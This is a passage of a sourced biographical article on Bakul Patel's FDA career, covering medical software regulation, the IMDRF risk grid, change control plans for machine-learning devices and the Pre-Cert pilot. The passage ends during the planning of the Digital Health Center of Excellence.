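# Bakul Patel's career in medical software regulation, from the FDA to Google

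## Engineering training, industry work and the move to the FDA

Bakul Patel is an engineer who spent more than 13 years at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He led policy on medical software there and in 2020 became the first director of the Digital Health Center of Excellence. In May 2022 he announced that he was joining Google as senior director for global digital health strategy and regulatory affairs, according to Medtech Insight's *Google Taps Former FDA Digital Health Leader*.

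### What the FDA asks of a medical device

Every FDA job title on record for Patel before 2020 was at the agency's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH). Jeffrey Shuren became the center's director in January 2010. According to his FDA web profile, *Meet Jeffrey E. Shuren, M.D., J.D*, CDRH is responsible for assuring the safety, effectiveness and quality of medical devices and the safety of products that emit radiation, such as microwave ovens and cell phones, and for fostering innovation in devices.

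Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The 1976 Medical Device Amendments put products meant to diagnose, treat or manage disease under the FDA, and these can include software. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, trace the agency's software policy back to a 1987 draft. Under that draft, the FDA did not require notice before sale for general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, or programs that left room for "competent human intervention", roughly a clinician able to catch a bad output. A 1989 draft repeated these rules, and the FDA worked from it for almost 20 years, until about the time Patel arrived. Congress narrowed the legal definition of a device in December 2016, when the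 21st Century Cures Act excluded some kinds of software, such as programs that only transfer or display another device's data. Regulators now use the term software as a medical device (SaMD) for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device.

How much checking a device gets before sale depends on its risk, which the FDA classes as low (Class I), moderate (Class II) or high (Class III). In a 2012 interview with the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), Patel explained that only Class II and Class III apps needed premarket review, the FDA's check before a product may go on sale. He thought most medical apps then on the market were probably Class I, so their makers had only to register and follow good quality management. People new to the field often did not know this. A year earlier, Patel had stressed that the FDA's planned guidance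 on apps would most help developers who had never worked in the device industry, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Wants Mobile App Guidance To Connect With Device-Reg-Naïve Developers* (2011).

The most common form of premarket review, the 510(k), is named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker picks a "predicate", a device already legally on the US market, and argues that the new product is substantially equivalent to it. The maker must submit this argument at least 90 days before the product goes on sale, according to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). In early 2009, soon after Patel joined, the FDA explained that a new device passes this test if it is at least as safe and effective as its predicate. The maker may not sell the device until the agency issues an order finding it substantially equivalent, usually within 90 days. The FDA does not inspect the maker's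 facilities before clearance but may do so at any time afterwards.

A novel device of low or moderate risk may have no predicate. Its maker can use the De Novo route instead, and the device can then serve as a predicate for later ones. Watson and colleagues give the example of Natural Cycles, a menstrual cycle tracking app that went through De Novo, and a rival app, Clue, that then received 510(k) clearance by comparison with it. Class III devices generally face the more demanding premarket approval.

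In September 2010, when Patel was beginning to speak publicly for the FDA, he told a telemedicine meeting that CDRH was re-examining the 510(k), according to Telemedicine News' *FDA & Health Innovation* (2010). Two internal groups had published preliminary reports that August. They recommended, among other things, clarifying the key terms in "substantial equivalence" and creating an easier path for novel, lower-risk devices.

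### Why software fits the process badly

FDA's *510(k) Clearances* states that a company needs a new submission if it changes an already cleared device so significantly that the change could affect safety or effectiveness. This is manageable for hardware makers, who rarely have to submit again because a traditional device may take years to modify. Software may need an update every month or every week, a contrast that Al-Faruque (2022) reported in *Outgoing CDRH digital health chief* from an interview with Patel. A developer releasing weekly would release about a dozen versions in the 90 days that a single review usually takes.

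Most of those versions would not need a 510(k), because a new color scheme or a faster login leaves safety alone. But someone has to make that judgment for every release, and the FDA has published separate guidance on how to make it for software. Where a change does cross the line, the improved version waits for clearance while patients go on using the old one. Programs that learn from data are harder still, since their behavior may shift over time, as Watson and colleagues point out. (They worked for Pear Therapeutics and Sanofi, companies with an interest in lighter rules, though the mechanism they describe is plain enough without them.)

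Patel did not always accept criticism of the FDA's timetable. At a health IT conference in 2014, he answered critics by saying that the agency had met the 90-day timeframe in 80 percent of cases and that the great majority of apps needed no active oversight anyway, according to Health Data Management's *HIMSS14* (2014). His second argument is stronger, because the critics objected to the timetable itself, and meeting a 90-day target shows only that the FDA mostly kept to it. A few months later, Patel described apps as an ecosystem of their own, in which products "live, die and sort of recycle again". Barajas (2014) quoted this remark in *FDA regulation can't keep pace with new mobile health apps* and noted that hundreds of new health apps were appearing each month.

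Patel worked mainly through guidance documents in these years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance creates no legally enforceable rights or responsibilities and does not bind the public or the FDA. A company may take a different approach if it complies with the statutes and regulations. FDA's *Guidances* describes these documents as the agency's current thinking, to be treated as recommendations unless the text cites a specific legal requirement.

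FDA guidance cannot add or repeal legal duties. The agency can use it to explain how it interprets the law and to announce where it will not enforce its requirements. Patel told AAMI that under this second use, called "enforcement discretion", the agency may choose not to enforce its requirements for an app that meets the legal definition of a device, because the risk to patients is low. The agency could revise such a policy after developers have come to rely on it, but Patel said any blanket change would go through open public comment.

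### Degrees and industry years

Patel holds a master's degree in electronic systems engineering from the University of Regina in Canada and an MBA in international business from Johns Hopkins University. His FDA-era biographies, such as the one in Duke-Margolis' *mHealth as a Source of Real World Data* (2017), list both degrees, as does the current one on his employer's site, Google Research's *Bakul Patel*. Neither of these two gives dates. The evidence for his first degree is weaker. The Org's *Bakul Patel*, a page on a website that compiles company organization charts, lists a bachelor's in electronics and communications from Karnatak University in India. That is a natural first step towards the Regina degree, but the official biographies don't include it.

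Before joining the FDA, Patel held "key leadership positions" in telecommunications, semiconductor capital equipment (the machines that chip factories use), wireless and information technology, according to the official account. Its one sentence on these positions appears nearly word for word in the Duke-Margolis biography, in Diabetes Technology Society's *Bakul Patel, MSEE, MBA* and in Government Executive's *Bakul Patel, MSEE, MBA*. All three are copies of one text, most likely supplied by Patel or the FDA, so they don't independently confirm it. The text also mentions work on modernizing government systems and experience with Lean Six Sigma, a method of measuring a process to reduce waste and defects. It doesn't include any employers, job titles or years.

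The Org does list employers: Axcelis Technologies, EMC, Torres AES and Accutrak Systems. Axcelis, which makes equipment for chip factories, and EMC, which sold data storage, fit the official sentence well. But the page lists Patel as a current partner and senior project manager at Accutrak, alongside his Google job. It also credits him with 25 years in "the medical device and software industries", though no official biography mentions a device company. The list is plausible but unconfirmed, and it gives no dates.

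While Patel was running the Center of Excellence, the podcast DarshanTalks introduced him as having over 28 years of experience, in fields that included software engineering, embedded systems (computers built into other equipment), wireless communication, robotics and control systems. Counting back from 2020 or 2021 puts the start of his career in the early 1990s, roughly 15 years before he joined the FDA. The 28-year figure comes from a guest introduction, so it is weak evidence.

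When he joined Google, Patel wrote on LinkedIn that he was a "technology person" before he became a "policy wonk" at the FDA, according to The Quint's *Indian American Bakul Patel to head Google's global digital health strategy*. American Kahani's *Indian American Bakul Patel Joins Google Health as Senior Director* reported that, in the same post, he said this mindset had continued to guide his work. His degrees support the order he gives, but almost nothing is documented about what he built or managed in industry.

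### From policy adviser to division director

Patel's own account is the source for when he joined the FDA. In the LinkedIn post of 30 April 2022 announcing his departure, he wrote of a journey "since 2008". This is consistent with Al-Faruque's figure of more than 13 years of service. Patel's first position at the agency is not on public record, and the earliest evidence of his work there dates from 2010.

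After that, his titles appear in other people's reports. The dates below show when a source used a title, which Patel may already have held for some time. He moved up from adviser between July 2014 and 21 April 2015, when he spoke at a food and drug law conference as associate director for digital health, according to the National Law Review (2015). *FDA establishes Digital Health Center of Excellence*, by Muoio, gives his last title before the Center of Excellence.

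| Date | Title at CDRH | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Policy advisor | Telemedicine News |
| September 2011 | Policy advisor | The Gray Sheet |
| Fall 2012 | Senior policy advisor to the center director | AAMI |
| July 2014 | Senior policy adviser | Barajas |
| April 2015 | Associate director for digital health, Office of the Center Director | National Law Review |
| June 2017 | Associate director for digital health | Duke-Margolis |
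| Until September 2020 | Director, Division of Digital Health | Muoio |

The date Patel became division director is missing. Medtech Insight's *Profile*, which includes a photograph of him at a 2019 conference, still lists him as associate director.

When the FDA appointed Patel to the new center, it said he had "led" its regulatory and scientific work on digital health devices since 2010, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA establishes health innovation center*. The table gives his 2010 title as policy advisor and shows no formal post with digital health in its name until 2015. He may well have been the person doing the work before then, since the agency kept sending him out to explain it.

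### Liaison with the FCC and the health IT coordinator

Patel's FDA biographies also describe him as a liaison "between" the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which coordinates policy on electronic health records. This presumably means that he was the FDA's liaison to both. Unlike his years in industry, this role is also recorded in other agencies' papers.

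The record of Patel's work at the FDA begins with wireless devices. The maker of a heart monitor that sends its readings by radio must satisfy both the FCC, which oversees the airwaves, and the FDA, which is responsible for the device's safety. The FCC's National Broadband Plan of March 2010 recommended that the agencies clarify their requirements for such products and make approval more efficient. They held a joint public meeting that July, and the notice from the FCC (2010) listed Patel as the FDA's contact. In *Enabling the Convergence of Communications and Medical Systems*, delivered at the meeting, FCC chairman Genachowski (2010) announced a memorandum of understanding on sharing information and a joint statement of principles. When he thanked the staff who had organized the program, he named two people from the FDA, CDRH director Shuren and Patel.

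Mohit Kaushal, a physician, led the FCC's health care team. According to his biography in the Duke-Margolis document, the collaboration his team started led to the FDA's guidance on mobile medical apps, the policy that made Patel known. That account is a generous reading of his own team's part.

Congress brought in ONC through the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, which called for a proposed strategy for regulating health IT according to risk, without duplicating regulation across agencies. An outside workgroup spent three months on recommendations in 2013. In *FDASIA Committee Report*, its chair, Bates, lists the members, including Patel for the FDA, Jodi Daniel of ONC and Matthew Quinn of the FCC. The group advised using a product's functionality as a main criterion for deciding what to regulate. The three agencies then wrote the framework themselves.

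When the agencies released the framework in 2014, Patel presented it in a post under his own name. It sorted health IT by function, regardless of platform. Billing and scheduling software needed no additional oversight. The FDA did not intend to focus its oversight on health management software, such as systems for entering doctors' orders, even if it met the definition of a device. It would continue to focus on software with medical device functions, such as programs that detect signs of disease or plan radiation treatment, and the agencies proposed no new areas of FDA oversight. Patel was still working with the FCC the following spring, when he sat on the planning committee for a joint workshop on test beds for wireless medical devices, according to the program of the FCC's *Promoting Medical Technology Innovation* (2015).

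## Rules for medical apps, software and machine learning

### Judging the function instead of the phone

The FDA was already treating phone apps according to their function when the three agencies sorted health IT that way in 2014. It had withdrawn its 1989 draft software policy in 2005 without issuing a general replacement. On 25 September 2013 it published the guidance on mobile medical apps that Patel had been promoting since at least 2011. The agency revised the guidance in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*. The 2019 revision changed "mobile application" to "software function" because the policy applied to desktop computers as much as to phones. The FDA still listed the 2022 edition as final in September 2026.

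Whether software counts as a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it to do. One example in FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) is an app that switches on a phone's light. The app is not a device if the maker sells it for general lighting, but if the maker promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope. Companies that only make the phone or run the app store are not device manufacturers, as long as they don't market the phone for medical use.

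Suppose a company sells a diabetes app with four functions. The first is a food diary for general healthy eating, which the FDA does not count as a device. The second coaches users with diabetes on diet and exercise. It may count as a device because it addresses a disease, but its risk is low enough for enforcement discretion. The third reads test strips through an attachment, which turns the phone into a glucose meter, so the maker must meet the requirements for glucose meters. The fourth calculates an insulin dose for the individual user, and the FDA regulates it because it recommends treatment to a patient. The agency concentrates on functions that could endanger a patient if they failed, for example by giving a wrong glucose reading or insulin dose.

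The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made this division of products law. It excludes administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage, transfer or display of data, and some limited support for clinical decisions. When a product combines these with device functions, the FDA may not regulate the excluded functions as devices, but it may assess their effect on the functions it reviews.

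FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains how this works in practice. A function is a "distinct purpose of the product", so software that stores, transfers and analyzes data has three. The maker works out whether any other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the one under review and, if so, whether the effect could be harmful. In the diabetes app, the food diary would matter if the dose calculator used its carbohydrate figures, because a diary error could then cause a wrong dose. The FDA would not review the diary for its own sake, but it would expect the maker to document the link and control the risk. It also recommends keeping the reviewed function's code and data as separate as possible from the rest.

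*Regulating AI/ML-SaMD in the US* (2024), a slide deck from Patel's later employer, Google, dates function-based regulation to the FDA in 2012 and describes it as "adopted in 2016 law". The Act does treat the function as the thing to be regulated, and the FDA's final guidance came three years before it. The FDA's approach therefore probably influenced the Act, but the timing doesn't prove it, and the outside workgroup had also recommended sorting products by function in 2013.

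Clinical decision support, software that helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment, was harder to classify. The Cures Act excludes it only under several conditions, one of which is that the maker does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on its recommendations. In 2019 the FDA proposed a four-factor test. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, many developers struggled to reconcile this test with the agency's risk-based approach and its other software guidance, which overlapped and sometimes conflicted. The FDA issued its final guidance on 28 September 2022, after Patel had left. At least one law firm, Cooley, saw a major change in the documents released that day, as the title of its *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) indicates.

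### A shared definition and a risk grid

Regulators in other countries were dealing with the same products under different names and rules. They took up the problem in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group that agrees on common definitions and methods. According to National Law Review's *Steps Toward More Harmonized Regulation* (2014), an FDA official led the forum's software working group, which included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, trade associations and some companies. As the working group's chair, Patel (2014) presented its nearly finished risk framework in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*.

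The forum had already settled the definition in December 2013, according to IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014). SaMD must serve its medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, so the definition excludes software that exists to drive such a device. The dose calculator in the diabetes app is SaMD, but an app that controls an insulin pump is not, although the FDA does regulate it.

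The risk framework followed on 18 September 2014 in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device*. Jeffrey Shuren, Patel's director at CDRH, signed it as IMDRF chair. Existing rules mostly dealt with software inside hardware and focused on physical harm, such as injury from the energy a device sends into the body. A program that reads a scan causes harm indirectly, when someone acts on a wrong answer. The working group therefore ranked software by how much depends on the information it provides.

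One axis of its grid is the patient's situation. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious if the disease progresses moderately and treatment is not normally urgent, but a correct diagnosis is still important to avoid unnecessary procedures or irreversible harm. Non-serious situations change slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

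The other axis is how the information is used. Software treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives care if it helps guide a clinician towards a diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease. It informs care if no one will act on its output in the near term. The categories run from I, the lowest impact, to IV, the highest.

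| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that analyzes brain images from patients with acute stroke belongs in category IV because it diagnoses in a critical situation. It has to quickly distinguish a blocked vessel from a bleed so that doctors can decide whether to start treatment that restores blood flow. A program that analyzes heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm belongs in category II because it drives care in a serious situation. The category also depends on the intended user. If lay people are to use software in a serious situation without specialist support, the framework treats the situation as critical, which would move the heart program up to category III.

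These categories have no legal force, though they are easy to confuse with the FDA's Classes I to III. IMDRF stated that the grid was not a regulatory classification and that regulators would need to do more work before using it as one. IMDRF's draft *Medical Device Software Considerations for Device and Risk Characterization* (2024) aimed to supplement the grid with guidance on describing a product and its risks.

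### Who created the term

Patel's FDA biography, in the copy at GovExec, says that he "created the term" software as a medical device in 2013 and that IMDRF established the definition under his leadership. IMDRF's 2024 draft instead credits IMDRF with introducing the concept in 2013. The FDA's guidance on apps also says IMDRF defined the term, but gives the year as 2014.

Both accounts can be true, since a chair may propose a phrase that the group then adopts. But only the biography attributes the wording to Patel, and the biography most likely comes from him or his employer. The August 2014 slides are good evidence that he chaired the work on the risk framework, but weaker evidence that he chaired the work on the definition, which the forum had finished eight months earlier. Patel can safely be credited with leading the international work. It is plausible but unconfirmed that he also coined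 the phrase.

The biography also says that regulators in the European Union, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Australia and the United States adopted the group's concepts and vocabulary. The United States' adoption is easy to confirm, because the FDA built its first proposal on machine learning around the grid.

### A plan for algorithms that change

The FDA published that proposal as a discussion paper on 2 April 2019 (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*). It appeared under the agency's name while Patel was leading digital health policy, so he oversaw the work but may not have written the paper himself.

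The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguishes between locked and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input, though it may be complex and its maker may replace it with a new version. An adaptive algorithm changes its own behavior through a defined learning process, so the same scan could produce different answers in March and June.

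Under the ordinary rules, a maker would need a new submission each time retraining significantly changed a model's performance. The FDA had not yet authorized any fully adaptive algorithm, according to Hogan Lovells' *An Intelligent Approach for Regulating Medical Device AI* (2019), but it had begun asking applicants to include protocols for later changes. It had also tried out such protocols with some genetic sequencing tests.

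The paper proposed that makers could submit a plan for future changes together with the original device. The plan had two parts:

- The pre-specifications described what the maker intended to change, such as the model's accuracy or the equipment it could take images from. They drew a boundary around the original product.
- The algorithm change protocol described how the maker would make those changes safely. It covered the collection of data and the separation of test data from training data, the method of retraining, the performance targets for a new version, and the way the maker would release it and notify users.

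If the FDA accepted the plan, the maker could make the changes it covered and just keep a record of them. The agency also expected the maker to monitor the software in real use and report periodically. A change outside the plan that kept the same intended use might need only a "focused review" of a revised plan. The FDA did not want plans to cover changes that would make the software's risk very different. For example, a maker could not use a plan for software that tracks healing scars to turn it into software that diagnoses melanoma.

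Even an improvement can fall outside a maker's plan for changing its software. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker has planned for better accuracy and fewer false alarms. After retraining, the model can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The agreed tests were not designed to check predictions, so the FDA may need to review a new plan before the maker can advertise this ability.

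### The skin-lesion example

The FDA's most detailed example is software that analyzes pictures of skin lesions. In the 2019 paper, the software initially runs on a smartphone and helps dermatologists. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) starts with a primary care product that its maker has validated with one specific camera. The software measures features such as color and growth over time to help with diagnosis.

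The maker wants the software to work on smartphones and tablets as well. Its authorized plan sets minimum specifications for their cameras, a minimum performance for the updated software and a method for testing it. The maker tests two smartphones. Both cameras meet the specifications, and the software performs statistically as well as it did with the original camera. Without needing a new submission, the maker updates the labeling, tells users which phones they can use and documents the change in its quality system.

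Using the software with a thermographic camera, which records heat, would require a new submission because the plan covered only ordinary two-dimensional cameras. So would a version for patients that advises them whether to see a dermatologist. The analysis might be identical, but a patient using it alone faces risks that the plan didn't address. In 2019 the FDA wrote that the patient version "may require" a new submission. By 2024 it said that one "would be required".

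A maker must follow the plan's method as well as stay within its list of changes. In another of the 2024 examples, a maker carries out a planned improvement to software that recommends ventilator settings, but needs a new submission because it has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one specified in the plan.

Skin lesion apps also expose a weakness in the risk grid. IMDRF placed software that photographs and monitors a lesion, to help a clinician decide whether it is malignant, in category III because the condition may be life-threatening. The FDA's 2019 paper described a very similar app as driving care in a "serious" situation, which is category II, yet elsewhere it called the diagnosis of melanoma critical. Differences between the two products' functions might explain some of this, but the grid evidently leaves room for judgment about how serious a condition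 is. That is tolerable because the grid is a shared vocabulary, but it would be more of a problem if the classification were binding.

### Criticism, the action plan and the 2022 statute

Early critics of the 2019 paper mostly objected to what it left unclear. Morgan Lewis wrote in *FDA Issues Proposal on Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Software* (2019) that companies still needed to know when such software was subject to FDA regulation. This was a fair point, since a plan for changes is of little use to a developer who can't tell whether the product is a device. The FDA addressed part of this question only in 2022, in its guidance on decision support. More than a hundred manufacturers, trade associations and others commented on the paper. According to JD Supra (2019), their support varied, and they largely urged the agency to clarify its expectations and align with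 groups already writing industry standards.

The FDA also asked patients, at an advisory committee meeting in October 2020, how it could help them trust such devices. Its wider reply to the comments was an action plan, which the new Digital Health Center of Excellence, under Patel, issued on 12 January 2021. The Google deck summarizes its five parts:

- develop the framework for planned changes, by now called the predetermined change control plan (PCCP);
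- support good machine learning practice, including work with others on consensus standards;
- make devices more transparent to patients;
- improve ways of measuring how well and how reliably algorithms perform;
- promote evidence from real-world use.

The standards work most directly addressed the commenters' main request. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. For example, developers should test a model on data independent of its training data, include study participants who represent the intended patients, judge the performance of clinician and software together, and monitor the model after release. The principles are short and general, but the FDA's 2024 guidance on PCCPs is more specific on some of the same points. Under that guidance, test data should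 generally come from several sites, different from those that supplied the training data.

In 2019 the FDA warned that it might need new legal authority to carry out its proposal in full. Congress provided it in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, about eight months after Patel announced his departure. The Act added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, if a change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has cleared or approved, the maker does not need a new 510(k) or, for a device with premarket approval, a supplemental application. The FDA may require the plan to include labeling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

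Section 515C also lets a competitor use a device with a PCCP as the predicate in a 510(k), but the competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, a product could reach the market because it resembled an update the agency had never examined.

The FDA issued draft guidance on PCCPs for machine learning in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final version differed little from the draft except that it covered AI generally. It keeps the ideas of 2019 but renames the pre-specifications the "Description of Modifications" and the change protocol the "Modification Protocol". A third part, the "Impact Assessment", sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the maker will reduce the risks. The statute is not limited to AI, and in August 2024 the agency published a separate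 draft on PCCPs for other devices, as King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes.

The FDA published a further edition of its AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA's website listed it as final in February 2026. An authorized plan becomes part of the device's description, so a company must make its updates exactly as specified, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Section 515C, unlike the guidance, has the force of law.

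The FDA wrote its 2019 paper with adaptive algorithms in mind, and its guidance allows for software that updates itself automatically. Yet according to the Google deck, no continuously learning system is known to be in use as SaMD. The deck also raises doubts about how well PCCPs would suit generative AI. So far, the clearest use for a PCCP is to let a company retrain or extend a locked model, test it and release the new version without waiting for another review.

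## The Pre-Cert pilot, the Center of Excellence and the 2022 departure

### Reviewing the company before the product

A predetermined change control plan saves a maker from repeated submissions, but only for one product and only for changes the maker foresaw. Patel had suggested a more radical approach in 2017, two years before the FDA proposed such plans. At a conference run by the device trade association AdvaMed, he suggested letting a company update its software without new 510(k) submissions as long as the FDA trusted the company to maintain a certain standard, according to Al-Faruque.

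The FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017. As the agency explained in the pilot's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), it assumed that companies with consistently rigorous development processes make safe and effective software. Some of the material in a submission describes those processes and applies to all of a company's products, so the FDA could check that part once for the whole company.

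FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* sets out the planned steps:

1. **Excellence appraisal.** The FDA judges whether the company has a culture of quality and organizational excellence.
2. **Review determination.** The FDA decides whether a particular product from that company needs premarket review at all.
3. **Streamlined review.** If it does, reviewers concentrate on how well the product itself performs, including in clinical use.
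4. **Monitoring.** The company tracks the product in ordinary use to verify that it remains safe and effective.

The appraisal rested on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and proactive culture (Ono and Iwasaki, 2022, *Comprehensive Analysis of Clinical Studies and Regulations of Therapeutic Applications*). The FDA looked for evidence of them in measurements companies already used to run their business, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks, in which a developer withdraws a faulty release and restores the previous version. It found these figures more informative than a company's written procedures alone.

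Under the ordinary rules, the maker of an insulin dose calculator, for example, has to explain in its submission how it tests code and controls changes. Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would already know this from the appraisal, and reviewers could go straight to whether the doses were right. RAPS reported that O'Leary, an FDA official, described the aim as replacing "episodic" oversight with a more continuous kind.

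### Nine companies and very few devices

More than 100 companies applied for the pilot, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and in September 2017 the FDA picked nine. The Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *FDA's Special Treatment Of Big Tech Faces Mounting Scrutiny* lists Apple, Samsung, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson and Roche among them. The FDA also picked Pear Therapeutics, which made apps that deliver behavioral therapy. The agency attributes the small number to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more parties for identical information.

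Taking part in the pilot did not entitle a company to lighter review. When the FDA authorized two Apple Watch apps in 2018, Patel had to clarify that neither had gone through a Pre-Cert review, according to Mulero (2018), in *Senators Urge FDA to Clarify Intentions for Digital Health Pre-Cert Program*. Somryst, Pear's insomnia app, also reached the market through ordinary review, whatever part it played in the tests. Ono and Iwasaki call it the first product cleared under Pre-Cert, but their own table lists an ordinary 510(k) clearance in March 2020, and the FDA states that every submission in its tests went through the traditional routes.

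In one of two tests of the idea, FDA staff returned to submissions they had already reviewed and asked whether a summary of a company's appraisal could replace some of the software documents. A bare statement that the company was precertified could work if nobody expected reviewers to re-examine the appraisal, and so could a full report. Summaries of medium length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal.

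For new products, volunteers submitted ordinary De Novo requests, which are used for novel devices without a predicate. The FDA planned to compare each request with a "mock" package that combined the company's appraisal with a streamlined review. It wanted to learn whether the mock package gave enough evidence of safety and effectiveness to support a decision.

This design produced little evidence because few devices qualified, with nine companies and only the De Novo route available. A De Novo decision can create "special controls", which are requirements for that type of device. These also apply to later products that claim equivalence to it, so rules written for the pilot would have covered companies that the FDA had never appraised. The agency also had no power to demand extra information. The participants volunteered plenty, but the FDA found it hard to turn their different records into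 one repeatable method.

Some of the trouble came from the FDA's decision to begin the appraisals without fixed criteria, which it made to keep the design open. The results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The agency eventually collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, but it still advised that any future program define in advance what an appraisal would evaluate and use specially trained teams.

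The FDA's most important finding was that appraisals could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A company could test the dose calculator's code thoroughly, for example, and still base the product on a poor formula. New legislation would not remove this limit on appraisals, although the FDA still thought they could shorten the remaining reviews.

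The FDA closed the pilot with a final report in September 2022. It judged the approach impractical under its existing legal powers and said a new approach would require legislation, which could add to the established routes without replacing them. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, later argued that the concept deserved a second look and more support from Congress (Silverman, in *Digital Health Precertification*).

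### What the FDA said about its legal authority

Four years earlier, on 10 October 2018, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith had raised the legal problem in a letter to FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb and CDRH director Jeffrey Shuren. They supported a new approach to digital health but wanted it to comply with current law and protect the public. *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices* (2018), from Warren's office, confirms the date and the main demands.

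Their letter was 12 pages long and contained more than two dozen questions, according to Mulero. They asked which powers the FDA was using for the pilot and whether it expected to need new ones to precertify companies outside the pilot. They feared an "entirely self-policing review system", open even to companies that made high-risk software and had no experience with medical devices. They also doubted that a planned national system for collecting real-world evidence would be ready to catch problems after products went on sale. MedTech Dive noted two further worries, that outside organizations might carry out the appraisals and that fewer submissions might reduce the FDA's income from user fees.

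Several Democratic senators, again including Warren and Murray, wrote on 30 October, evidently in 2019, since Warren was by then running for president. They asked whether streamlined approvals were turning Americans into guinea pigs. Lawmakers and legal experts were also complaining of secrecy, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's copy of the article.

Doubts about the law also came from industry. Brad Thompson, general counsel of the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had "waffled" over whether to build a program its existing powers could support. Kristin Zielinski Duggan, a device lawyer at Hogan Lovells, was more optimistic. She thought the agency had a lot of flexibility to streamline reviews and involve third parties, though perhaps not enough to do everything it planned, a caveat the pilot largely confirmed.

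Patel's statements about Pre-Cert changed. In 2018 he told Mulero's publication that it would be "available for pilot testing within FDA's current statutory and regulatory authorities" in 2019. In May 2022, just after leaving, he told Al-Faruque that the FDA had known from the start that it could not carry out the concept under its current authorities. He said the agency had meant to go as far as those authorities allowed and hoped to develop the full program later.

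The two statements are compatible if the earlier one covered only the pilot, but the FDA's documents make that reading harder to accept. According to its final report, the plans it published in 2019 covered using current authorities for "the eventual Pre-Cert Program" as well as the pilot. However, a roadmap in the FDA's 2020 update included identifying needs for statutory authority. The agency was therefore publicly considering new powers by 2020, but when the senators asked in 2018, its spokesperson said only that it was exploring how to run the pilot under existing law. Patel may well have known about the problem all along, but the public had less reason to know about it.

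In the 2022 interview, Patel said the FDA needed powers to:

- use real-world evidence from digital health products in decisions on marketing authorization;
- oversee products continuously;
- rely on a company's own appraisal to determine whether a product goes to market;
- require companies to report what they learn about their products from real-world evidence.

He also wanted the agency to implement the IMDRF risk grid, and he expected other needs to emerge, such as a new understanding of which changes to a learning algorithm count as significant.

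The FDA had already issued guidance in 2017 on using real-world evidence in device decisions, so Patel presumably wanted such evidence to be used more heavily and more regularly. Relying on a company's own appraisal is the most contentious item, because it comes closest to the self-policing that the senators feared. The FDA's findings four months later gave their concern some support.

### Building the Center of Excellence

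While the FDA was still testing Pre-Cert, it was also planning a permanent center for its digital health work, the Digital Health Center of Excellence, which it had proposed in its budget request for fiscal year 2019. In September 2018, Gottlieb said the center would help establish more efficient ways of regulating, consider building the capacity to recognize outside certifiers, and support a cybersecurity unit (Mulero, 2019, *Digital Health*).

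At a standards conference in April 2019, Patel described a more modest center. It would focus more on "connecting the dots" and making sure the FDA's centers shared what they knew than on centralizing resources. It would begin within CDRH and extend to the other centers over time, which would be difficult because some of them had made less use of digital health. It would also work with ONC, the health records coordinator, which Patel had long dealt with. He could not say when it would open, and guessed it would take between a few months and a few years. Some in the audience were impatient about Pre-Cert, which was still a pilot.

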